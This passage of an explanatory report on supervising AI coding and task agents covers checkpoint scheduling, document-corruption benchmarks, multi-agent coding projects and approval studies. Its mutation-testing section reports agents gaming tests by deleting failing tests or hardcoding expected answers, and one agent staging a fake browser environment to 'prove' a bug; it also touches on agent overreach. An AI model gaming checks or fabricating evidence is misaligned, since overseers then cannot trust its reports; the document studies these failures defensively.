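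This suggests placing checkpoints according to the kind of mistake, not only the number of steps. When the billing agent writes code that doesn't compile, the compiler reports it within seconds, and a human check there adds almost nothing. When the agent reads last year's tax table instead of this year's, the code compiles, runs, and passes any test that the agent built from the same table. A person should check the agent's choice of table right after it is made, even if that is only step 4. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) supports checking early, since it found that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks.

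### What the checks themselves cost

The spacing formula leaves out the time spent checking and repeating work. Suppose each step takes the agent five minutes, each check takes a person ten minutes, and a failed check means repeating everything since the last one. Completing n steps correctly then takes (5n + 10)/p^n minutes on average. With p = 0.95, the time per step is lowest at n = 5, about 9 minutes, compared with about 11 at n = 13. A 100-step job takes about 15 hours with a check after every fifth step. With a single check at the end, it would take about 60 days, because an attempt at all 100 steps succeeds about once in 169 tries.

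Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When the result looked wrong, most of them checked the steps from the beginning to find the first bad one, told the agent how to fix it, and had it redo only the work from that step on. Zhou and colleagues modeled this pattern. For each possible next checkpoint, their model adds up the expected time for confirming the result, finding the first error and redoing the work, plus the expected time for the rest of the job. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total. The steps can have different success rates, so the schedule places more checks where the agent is more likely to fail.

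Forty-eight people tried the schedule on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished 13.54% faster with checks along the way than with one check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. But the agents were simulated, with fixed errors and speed, and the model assumes that once an agent makes a mistake, everything afterwards is wrong until a person steps in. An agent that corrects its own mistakes needs fewer checks than the model schedules. The model also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, which fits the invoices better than the payment reminders.

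### Twenty edits with nobody checking

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what happens to a document when nobody checks it between edits. The Microsoft researchers built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark from 310 sets of real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Each editing task has an opposite that undoes it. For example, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into one file per expense category, then, in a fresh session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers didn't need to write correct answers. They ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and scored how much of the original content remained. Each field had its own scoring program, which didn't penalize harmless changes. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2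 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

All 19 models lost content, about half of it on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, preserving 80.9% after 20 edits, while Claude Opus 4.6 preserved 73.1% and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved practically all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' 98% standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

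Most of the damage came from a few large errors rather than the slow decay that the averages suggest. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the loss, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sequences had no such error in 20 edits. GPT-5.4's losses also slowed after the first round trip. It preserved 94.3% in that trip, and the same rate of loss would have left 56% after ten, but it preserved 71.5%. One likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others and are damaged early.

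Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code worsened their results by an average of six points. The researchers described their harness as basic, and they had left out tasks that a short program could solve.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later narrowed what people should conclude from the headline figure of 25%. The benchmark is a stress test with little human checking and doesn't measure whether a model completed the task or satisfied the user. Strong models lost roughly 19–34% over 20 edits overall, but less than 1% on average in Python. Microsoft added that the simple harness doesn't represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools.

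These are fair qualifications, and the models are also out of date. The newest ones tested are from early 2026, and scores within OpenAI's GPT family had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before that. This makes 25% an unreliable estimate of an agent's error rate in December 2026. The pattern of errors is more useful for planning a run, because a quick check after each edit can catch rare, large errors. For a ledger, a script can compare the number of entries and the total before and after. It needs both because the stronger models mostly corrupted content, while the weaker ones mostly deleted it.

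### Roles for one agent, and the number of agents

Once the checkpoints are in place, the person's role follows from them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

- An *operator* plans and runs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
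- A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended if its task is narrow enough. The same developer can therefore be an observer while the agent translates invoice calculations in a sealed copy, a consultant for the reminders and an approver for the database. Describing the whole run as "level 4" would hide most of these differences.

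The five roles also leave out how many agents a person oversees. Someone who approves the consequential actions of 20 agents has the same role as someone who does so for one, but has much less time for each decision. Osmani argues that most debates about autonomy mix up how far a person lets a single agent go with how well the person can coordinate many, and therefore separates the two into axes. "Agency" runs from an agent that suggests actions and waits to one that pursues a goal and returns with evidence. "Orchestration" runs from one agent in one thread to a system that turns a backlog into continuous work for many agents and involves a person only when something fails.

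Feng's roles are more useful for deciding who may do what in one part of a job, because each role comes with specific controls. Osmani's second axis is necessary for planning the person's day. A team can move along that axis by starting five more agents, without giving any agent more freedom, and each approval is then likely to get less attention.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers had a formula for this long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots one person can effectively operate the "fan-out":

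fan-out = time alone / attention time + 1

Time alone is how long a robot stays effective without attention, and attention time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. If a coding agent works usefully for 25 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a developer's attention, the fan-out is 25/10 + 1 = 3.5. The developer can keep three agents busy, but a fourth would spend part of its time waiting.

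Time alone counts only useful work, so an agent that runs for four hours but starts on an unworkable approach after 25 minutes has a time alone of 25 minutes. The measure can be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot has a longer time alone because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help, even though it gets no more done.

The formula is an upper limit in practice, because attention time grows with the number of agents. The person has to work out which agent needs help, then remember what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that regaining this context limits fan-out more than anything else. If that adds five minutes to each visit in the example, the fan-out falls to 25/15 + 1, or about 2.7. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues tested the two most common versions of the model in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) and found that both overestimate how many robots people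 manage. The overestimate grows as people misjudge what the robots can do.

Developers seem to end up with similar numbers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organization who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. In a second study, 16 developers completed 63% more tasks per unit of time when they had planning and logging tools and a dashboard showing which agent needed attention. At peak, they supervised one more agent on average, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks were short, so the result may not carry over to day-long runs.

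A team can also solve the formula for the attention time each visit takes. If each agent works usefully for 30 minutes and one person can keep only three of them busy, the attention time is 30/(3 − 1) = 15 minutes per visit, even if the person remembers typing for only two minutes.

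## Steering a coding task through specifications and tests

A developer who answers agents' questions one by one can keep about three agents busy. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, kept 16 running for two weeks, and the coding-tool company Cursor ran about 2,000 at once. They did this by putting the answers where the agents would find them: in a specification of what to build, tests, an existing program to compare results with, and rules for dividing up the work. These are all forms of steering, but very little of this steering appears in a log of human messages.

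Four projects from 2026 relied on such material in different ways. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions for a processor. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, described how Cursor's agents built a web browser called FastRender. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, used agents to translate part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described how agents translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, from Zig to Rust. The agents did most of that work in May, and the result was released to the public in the second half of the year.

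| | C compiler | FastRender | Ladybird port | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | About 25,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Time | Two weeks | Close to a week for the longest run | About two weeks | 11 days, then months of fixes |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not given, but trillions of tokens | Not given | About $165,000 at list prices |
| Tests | Existing suites and new tests by Carlini | Reference screenshots; authors of the tests not given | Existing suites | Existing suite |
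| Human input after the start | New tests and harness changes, no count | None within a run, new instructions between runs | Hundreds of short prompts | Monitoring and changes to the workflows, no count |
| Result | Compiles Linux, with help from another compiler | Shows some web pages, with visible errors | No regressions in the tests | In everyday use |

The two known costs per line are similar, about 20 cents for the compiler and 16 cents for Bun. Both cover only the models' tokens, not anyone's time. Willison (2026) quotes the Bun figure and points out that Anthropic's staff don't have to pay it, since Anthropic owns Bun.

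Only Kling gives even a rough count of interventions. If "hundreds" means 300, that is one prompt for about every 80 lines of Rust.

### What the specification leaves out

In a fairly short specification, Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler that would use no outside libraries, be compatible with the standard compiler GCC, compile the Linux kernel and support several kinds of processor. Carlini prescribed a few aspects of the design, such as the form in which the compiler holds a program while optimizing it, but not how to build them.

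A vague specification can waste a lot of work when hundreds of agents follow it. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recalls that telling agents to implement the web standards for a browser led them to spend much of their effort on features that few pages use. The instructions also didn't say that the browser should be reasonably fast, and the agents balanced speed against other goals only after the team added explicit requirements and time limits. Lin blames the specification, not the agents, for the structure of the first version, which had no JavaScript and could not grow into a full browser.

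Small changes in wording also affected the agents' behavior. When the instructions asked for "many tasks", the agents created only a few, but asking for 20 to 100 made them much more ambitious. Lin also found that a prohibition such as "no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish. These are impressions from watching many runs, and Lin gives no success rates for the different wordings.

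In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin explained that a person can stop one of these runs once it has started but cannot steer it. The longest run lasted about a week. The research project around it took about three weeks, during which the team reviewed the output and rewrote the instructions for the next run. The team therefore steered the browser's development between runs, even though the week-long run itself had no intervention.

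Kling and Sumner had a much more complete specification, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. They still had to decide how to express it in Rust. Kling did this prompt by prompt, while Sumner discussed it with Claude for about three hours and saved the result as a porting guide. Agents then wrote a second document recording how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory, which programmers must state in Rust but not in Zig. Sumner read both documents and tried them on three files before having the agents port all 1,448.

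### Tests as a to-do list

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Each agent started its session with no memory of earlier work. It read the progress notes, typically picked a failing test and tried to make it pass. The failing tests served as the agents' to-do list, so adding a test gave them another task.

Carlini kept adding tests to catch new kinds of mistakes as they came up. When new features began to break old ones near the end, Carlini set up a stricter check that ran on every change. These corrections had much the same function as the messages a developer would type to a chatbot, but they reached the agents as failed tests.

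The format of a test's output also affects the work, because everything an agent reads takes up its limited working memory. Carlini's tests therefore printed a few lines at most and saved the rest to a file. Claude also has no sense of time and can spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% sample. The sample stays the same for one agent but differs between agents. If 16 agents each run 10%, together they cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9^16).

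The method broke down at the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one giant task instead of hundreds of small ones, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a reference implementation, an existing program whose results count as correct. GCC played that part:

1. The harness compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler.
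2. If the kernel works, the fault isn't in the files that the agents' compiler handled.
3. If it doesn't work, the harness switches some of those files to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the suspects.

With one faulty file among 1,024, halving the suspects each time would find it in ten builds. The agents now met different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again. (Some bugs appeared only when two particular files came together, and finding those pairs took a further search.)

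This was directing, since a person supplied the idea that let 16 stuck agents make progress again. The idea changed the course of the project more than most messages could. However, nobody has measured its uplift by letting the agents continue without it, and they might have thought of using GCC themselves, given more time.

Kling used a reference implementation more strictly, requiring the Rust code to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the C++ code, including the intermediate instructions that the engine later executes. The Rust code caused no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the public test suite for JavaScript, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script, which covers combinations that no test author thought of. The disadvantage is that the Rust code also copies the old design.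 Kling admits that it reads like translated C++ and plans to simplify it later.

An exact reference also makes progress easy to measure. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports on a developer who is reconstructing the source code of a 2009 video game. So far, 83% of the game's functions match the original byte for byte, a measure that can't be used for a new program because there is no original to compare it with.

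### Rules for sharing the work

The agents in Carlini's harness work side by side, with none in charge of the others. To avoid doing the same job twice, an agent claims a task by adding a small text file named after it. If two agents claim the same task, Git, the software that tracks changes to the code, forces the second to choose another.

Cursor began with a similar idea, but put all the claims in one shared file that an agent had to lock before editing. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The agents also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Carlini's separate files probably caused less waiting, and the failing tests had already divided the work into pieces.

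Cursor's solution was a hierarchy of agents. A planner divides the goal into tasks and can start subplanners for parts of it. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports back. Lin removed another role, an agent that checked and combined all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

Rules of this kind can affect the cost of a task as much as its result. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared how Cursor's old and new systems built the database program SQLite from scratch. The better-coordinated system reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

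### The browser that would not compile

*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) describes an attempt to build FastRender from its published code two days after Cursor presented it. The build failed with 34 compiler errors. None of the latest 100 commits (saved changes) compiled cleanly either, and people or agents had merged recent changes even though the automatic checks were failing. Cursor hadn't identified a working version, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the screenshots.

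As embedding-shapes concedes, Lin's post never claimed that the browser worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was less careful. *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*, a Register column that brianpeiris reposted, quotes Truell's announcement, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," and his remark that "it kind of works." Truell also put the browser's size at more than 3 million lines, while Lin's post gave over 1 million and R&D World reports 1.3 million.

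Lin replied that the harness sometimes leaves the code incomplete but gets it working again, and merged a newer version that fixed the build. Willison followed the new instructions and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Jonas Nelle, who works on long-running agents at Cursor, said of the browser that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Fortune, 2026).

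Lin later explained that the broken commits were a deliberate trade-off. When the harness required every commit to be correct, one typo could stop the whole system, because agents left their own tasks to work on the same error. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady number of errors. This is a reasonable way to run hundreds of agents, but Lin added that such a system needs a final clean-up before release. The criticism was justified because Cursor published the code without a working version.

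The second complaint was about the words "from scratch". Programmers who looked through the code found parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, as well as the JavaScript engine QuickJS and the page layout library Taffy. Lin told Willison that the agents had picked nearly all of these themselves. One agent apparently brought in QuickJS rather than wait for other agents to finish their own JavaScript engine. Lin conceded that the instructions had never specified which components the agents should write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed the libraries they must not use.

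Several parts of the browser were not built "from scratch". But the accusation that the agents had only repackaged Servo is overstated. Willison noted that an existing engine would have been unlikely to make such obvious drawing errors.

The critic, embedding-shapes, then tried the job with much more direct supervision. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that embedding-shapes spent three days steering a single agent to build a 20,000-line browser that displays web pages without any outside Rust libraries. FastRender had about 80 times as many lines. Nobody seems to have tested the two browsers on the same pages, so this doesn't prove that close steering works better, but it does show that line counts are not very informative.

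Newer models have made building a web browser less daunting. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes another attempt, begun in October to see how a completely autonomous system behaves on a large project. After seven weeks, the browser could display a post on the social network X. In January, one of Cursor's agents had turned JavaScript off because the engine wasn't ready.

### A million lines of Rust for Bun

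Sumner's project also went through a stage when nothing worked. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, about 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in roughly two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. After that, they got Bun's individual commands running and worked through its test suite.

The first attempt had gone wrong in about two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code ran Git commands that hid or discarded one another's work. Sumner told Claude to forbid those commands in the agents' instructions, and later split the agents among four copies of the code.

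For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output for problems and, on finding one, had Claude change the process that had produced the bad code so that later files wouldn't have the same mistake. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They once caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

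The tests made it possible to judge a million lines of code that no one was going to read in full. Bun's suite makes about a million checks and is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and the Rust versions. The people who wrote the tests steered the rewrite through them, although they did not know there would be one.

Bun offers better evidence than FastRender that the result works. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17 and that barely anyone noticed, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code in July and found a version number newer than any official Bun release. 凤凰网's *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (2026), which covered the official release of Bun 1.4 in early September, reports that agents continued to fix bugs for months before it. Anthropic owns Bun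 and sells the model, so it has an incentive to present the project well, but people download Bun more than 22 million times a month and would notice if it stopped working.

### Planting a fault to test the tests

Tests are useful for steering only if they fail when the code is wrong. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) notes that agents sometimes get around tests by deleting a failing test, removing it from the build, or writing the expected answer into the code. Luu's *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes a more elaborate case, in which an agent claimed to have found the change that introduced a bug and produced a convincing video of the program before and after that change. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage it.

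Tests can miss faults in an agent's code even when the agent doesn't cheat. Mutation testing can reveal what they miss. A person or a tool plants a small fault in working code, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the suite can detect that fault; otherwise, the mutant has survived and the suite has a gap.

Suppose the billing program takes 10% off every invoice of €100 or more:

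```
def amount_due(total):
    return total * 0.9 if total >= 100 else total
```

The agent has written two tests, one for an invoice of €200 and one for €50, and both pass. The table shows the test results for two mutants and for a version in which the agent cheats. The last column is for a test that a person adds afterwards.

| Version | €200 becomes €180 | €50 stays €50 | €100 becomes €90 |
|---|---|---|---|
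| Correct code | pass | pass | pass |
| Mutant with 0.8 instead of 0.9 | fail | pass | fail |
| Mutant with > instead of >= | pass | pass | fail |
| Cheat that returns 180 for 200 and changes nothing else | pass | pass | fail |

One of the two mutants survives the first two tests because neither uses an invoice of exactly €100. The third test does, so it catches that mutant, and it also catches the cheat. An agent could still write the answer for €100 into the code, so it helps to keep some tests where the agent can't read them, or to compare the new program's results with the old program's on random invoices.

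A planted fault would also have exposed the problem in the checkout run. If the developer had moved the fraud check to after the payment and run the tests, every test would have passed, showing that none of them verified that the fraud check came first.

The method is slow because every mutant needs its own test run. With a suite that takes 20 minutes, 1,000 mutants take about two weeks on one machine, so it makes sense to start with the code that handles money or data. Some mutants are also harmless, and no test could detect them. For example, in a function that returns the larger of two numbers, replacing > with >= never changes the result.

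Gorman argues that mutation testing usually reveals a high probability that unattended agents have produced broken code. But a surviving mutant shows only that the tests would miss a particular fault, not that the code contains one. Gorman gives no figures, and is too sweeping in saying that Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler "didn't work".

The compiler produced a working Linux kernel for three families of processors and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. On ordinary PCs, however, Linux starts with a piece of code that can be at most 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that part instead. The demonstration also used GCC's tools for the last steps of building a program, because the agents' own were still buggy. With every optimization on, the agents' compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every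 optimization off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but the fixes kept breaking other things.

A 99% pass rate can also sound better than it is, because on a suite as large as test262 it would mean about 529 failures. Kling's port had no regressions on that suite. Carlini warns that when tests pass, people can easily believe that an unattended agent has finished, although it rarely has.

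### What "no human wrote code" establishes

InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) reports that agents built the system for ads in ChatGPT with no human-written code. In the same talk, OpenAI's Brian Yang described layers of tests, closed environments for the agents, batched reviews of changes, and engineers acting as the agents' managers. The lack of human-written code means only that models produced the program's text, which is consistent with engineers managing the work.

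That alone is a big change. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year for the Bun port, and Kling expected the Ladybird port to take several months by hand. But you can't tell from the phrase who decided what to build or when it was good enough. Agents also wrote Kling's translation, but Kling decided what to port, in which order, and what the Rust code should look like, and called the work "human-directed, not autonomous code generation". Even Lin, whose agents ran for a week without a message, writes that the "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans."

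The specifications and tests don't deserve all the credit either. Carlini has given the compiler project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. A better model probably explains much of the improvement, though Carlini doesn't say how much the harness changed between attempts.

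The phrase also leaves open who answers for the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review of the C compiler by Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers and languages. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation. In June, Kling turned a similar view into a rule for Ladybird, requiring the people who introduce a change to be the ones who decide that it belongs in the project and who answer for the consequences (quoted in Willison, 2026).

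In the Bun project, agents wrote about a million lines of Rust in 11 days. They had the Zig program, a test suite with about a million checks, a porting guide, and an engineer who kept correcting the workflows. A claim about this result would have to list those resources for readers to be able to check it.

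## Approving, interrupting and correcting an agent while it works

Specifications and tests can only cover what somebody thought of beforehand. When something else comes up during a run, a person can respond in three ways. Approving means allowing or refusing an action the agent has proposed. Interrupting means stopping the agent while it is working. Correcting means giving it content that changes what it does next.

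Like signing off, each of these works only if the person understands the state of the run, has time to act and can change what happens next. (Encouragement such as "keep going" requires less, because a person can type it without knowing what the agent is doing.) In the billing project, the three might look like this.

| Intervention | What the person must understand | Time to act | What must be possible |
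|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the deletion of the old database | What the command will delete, and whether a backup exists | As long as the agent waits | A refusal blocks the command |
| Interrupting an agent that keeps retrying a failed fix | That the attempts are going nowhere | Until the budget runs out | The stop signal reaches the running process |
| Correcting the choice of tax table | Which table is right, and what the agent has built on the wrong one | Until invoices go out | The agent can redo the affected steps |

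The time needed to stop an agent is easy to underestimate, because the agent keeps acting while its owner reacts. If an agent deletes 20 emails every ten seconds, and its owner needs one minute to notice and three more to reach the machine, the agent will have deleted 480 emails by then. An approval request prevents this loss by making the agent wait, but the owner has to answer a question, which is the cost *c* in the ask-or-act rule.

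### Control without constant intervention

Philosophers studied this problem earlier in autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person in the loop whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options to control anything.

They propose two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

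Tracking includes being able to change what the agent does next. If the head of customer service has a good reason to hold back the payment reminders, the agent has to hold them back. Understanding the run matters more for tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can influence a system without understanding what it can really do, and that it may then be unfair to blame them for the outcome.

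An agent can meet the tracking condition without anyone intervening in real time. For example, if its permissions keep it away from the live shop, it still responds to its owner's reasons while the owner sleeps. But an agent may not be under meaningful control if it requests fifty approvals from someone who can't read the commands. The two conditions are therefore a better test of oversight than the number of interventions, though they don't specify how quickly a person must be able to step in.

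### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code suggests that people move from approving to interrupting as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

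Anthropic interprets the figures as a sign that experienced users stop checking each action and watch for trouble instead. The figures also fit other explanations. Someone who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, so turning approvals off may in itself lead to more interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

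The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops Anthropic sampled, it was offering a choice between approaches, and in only 11% was it seeking approval or confirmation. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Anthropic acknowledges that these figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

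The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, so most turns left little time to intervene. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. The cutoff fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

Inside Anthropic, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures don't show that intervening less improved results, because nobody assigned employees to intervene more or less often, and the models, the product and the tasks all changed over those months. The higher success rate could also have caused the drop in interventions, since people have fewer reasons to intervene when an agent succeeds.

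The two figures may not describe the same sessions, because the success rate covers only the most difficult category of task, while the intervention count is an average per session. Claude judged both task difficulty and success.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. If each turn has an independent 9% chance of being interrupted, about 31% of four-turn sessions would contain an interruption, compared with 19% at the newcomers' rate of 5%.

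The later study also offers some evidence that understanding matters when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices ended in verified success, compared with 15% with experts, after controlling for the kind and estimated value of the work. However, Claude rated each person's expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person. Claude may therefore have rated some people as more expert because their corrections worked.

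### A plan, a question or another attempt

An experiment can separate these influences better than usage data can. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 programming tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. The tasks include building software from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and restructuring code. A run succeeded only if it passed every test of the new requirements and broke nothing that already worked.

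The researchers tried five conditions:

- *Alone*: the agent makes one attempt.
- *Test feedback*: the agent sees its test results and tries again, for up to three rounds in all.
- *Plan*: the agent starts with a plan from a person that contains no specific code.
- *Questions*: the agent may ask for help up to three times. The person explains the next steps but refuses to give it code.
- *Plan and questions*: the agent gets both.

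| Condition | Codex: success | Minutes | Interventions per task | Claude Code: success | Minutes | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 15.0% | 8.8 | – | 16.7% | 17.6 | – |
| Test feedback | 40.0% | 26.7 | – | 55.0% | 43.8 | – |
| Plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | – | 58.3% | 15.4 | – |
| Questions | 45.0% | 25.9 | 2.7 | 58.3% | 39.6 | 2.4 |
| Plan and questions | 50.0% | 22.4 | 2.2 | 61.7% | 35.4 | 2.1 |

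Answering Claude Code's questions raised its success rate by 41.6 percentage points over a single unaided attempt. Test feedback, which required no help from a person during the run, raised it by only 3.3 points less, a difference of less than one task out of 20. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the answers, because test results also give the agent information. A neutral control would be to send the agent a reply without content each time it asked a question.

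The plan produced the more impressive result, bringing Claude Code to 58.3% in about a third of the time that test feedback took to reach 55.0%. One reason for caution is that the benchmark includes a human-written solution for every task, so whoever wrote the plans may have known an approach that worked, which a developer planning a new program usually doesn't.

Giving Claude Code a plan first reduced the average number of interventions from 2.4 to 2.1 per task, or about six fewer over 20 tasks. Because requests were capped at three per task, these counts don't show how much help the agents would have requested without a limit. Codex averaged 2.7 without a plan, so it must have used all three requests on at least 70% of the tasks. Writing a plan also moves some of the person's work to the start, and the count leaves that work out, so the total amount of steering may well have gone up.

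The experiment tested people answering an agent's questions, but not people interrupting when they noticed a problem. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found a common failure in which the agent made a superficial fix, ran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until it ran out of steps. Interruptions might have helped, because an agent that doesn't recognize its plan as hopeless won't necessarily ask for help. The experiment also used GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are well behind current models, so the success rates are weak evidence of what an agent can do alone in December 2026.

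### Measuring the response to a correction

Wang and colleagues give a formula for steerability, their measure of how closely an agent follows an intervention. They divide a run into segments, each with a control point where a person could intervene, such as a choice between designs or a request for confirmation. After an intervention, the agent produces a changed run τ′. Somebody compares this with a reference run τ\*, which carries out the change the person intended. The steerability of agent *C* with person *H* is

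S(H, C) = E[sim(τ′, τ\*)]

where sim is a similarity score and E is the average over control points and interventions. For example, let the similarity be the share of intended changes that the billing agent makes. If it makes nine out of ten after one correction and five out of ten after another, S is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7.

An agent could score well by offering control points only where nothing important is at stake. If it asks about the color of a button, follows the answer, and never mentions that it's about to change the database, S is 1. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest another measure, structural steerability, which compares the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration. Both measures need someone to produce a reference. Because there are often several good ways to carry out a correction, a low score may only mean that the agent chose a different one from the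 reference.

People also tend to notice a mistake some time after the agent has made it. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found their usual options too crude because continuing could spread the error and restarting threw away good work. The researchers built VibeTrace, a tool that draws a run as a branching diagram and lets a person start a new branch from any earlier step. If the mistake happened at step 60, for example, the person can branch from there without repeating the 59 good steps before it.

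One user had an agent build a web application that suggests meals. After settling the features with him, the agent chose a visual style without asking, and he disliked it. He went back to the step just before development began and told the agent to discuss the design first. The new branch kept the agreed features and suited his taste better.

In a controlled test, 20 people answered questions about recorded runs, such as where an error had occurred. With VibeTrace, they were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and about 100 seconds with ordinary logs. This is good evidence that the diagram helps people understand a run, but the test didn't measure whether it made their corrections work better.

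Yan and colleagues also had VibeTrace turn feedback into reusable advice for later tasks. The success rate on 20 new tasks, each run five times, rose from 65% to 68%, a difference of three runs in 100 that could be due to chance. The feedback came from scripted messages based on the test results, not from people. Going back to an earlier step and starting a new branch also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

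### Approval by habit

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested what approvals stop by having 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

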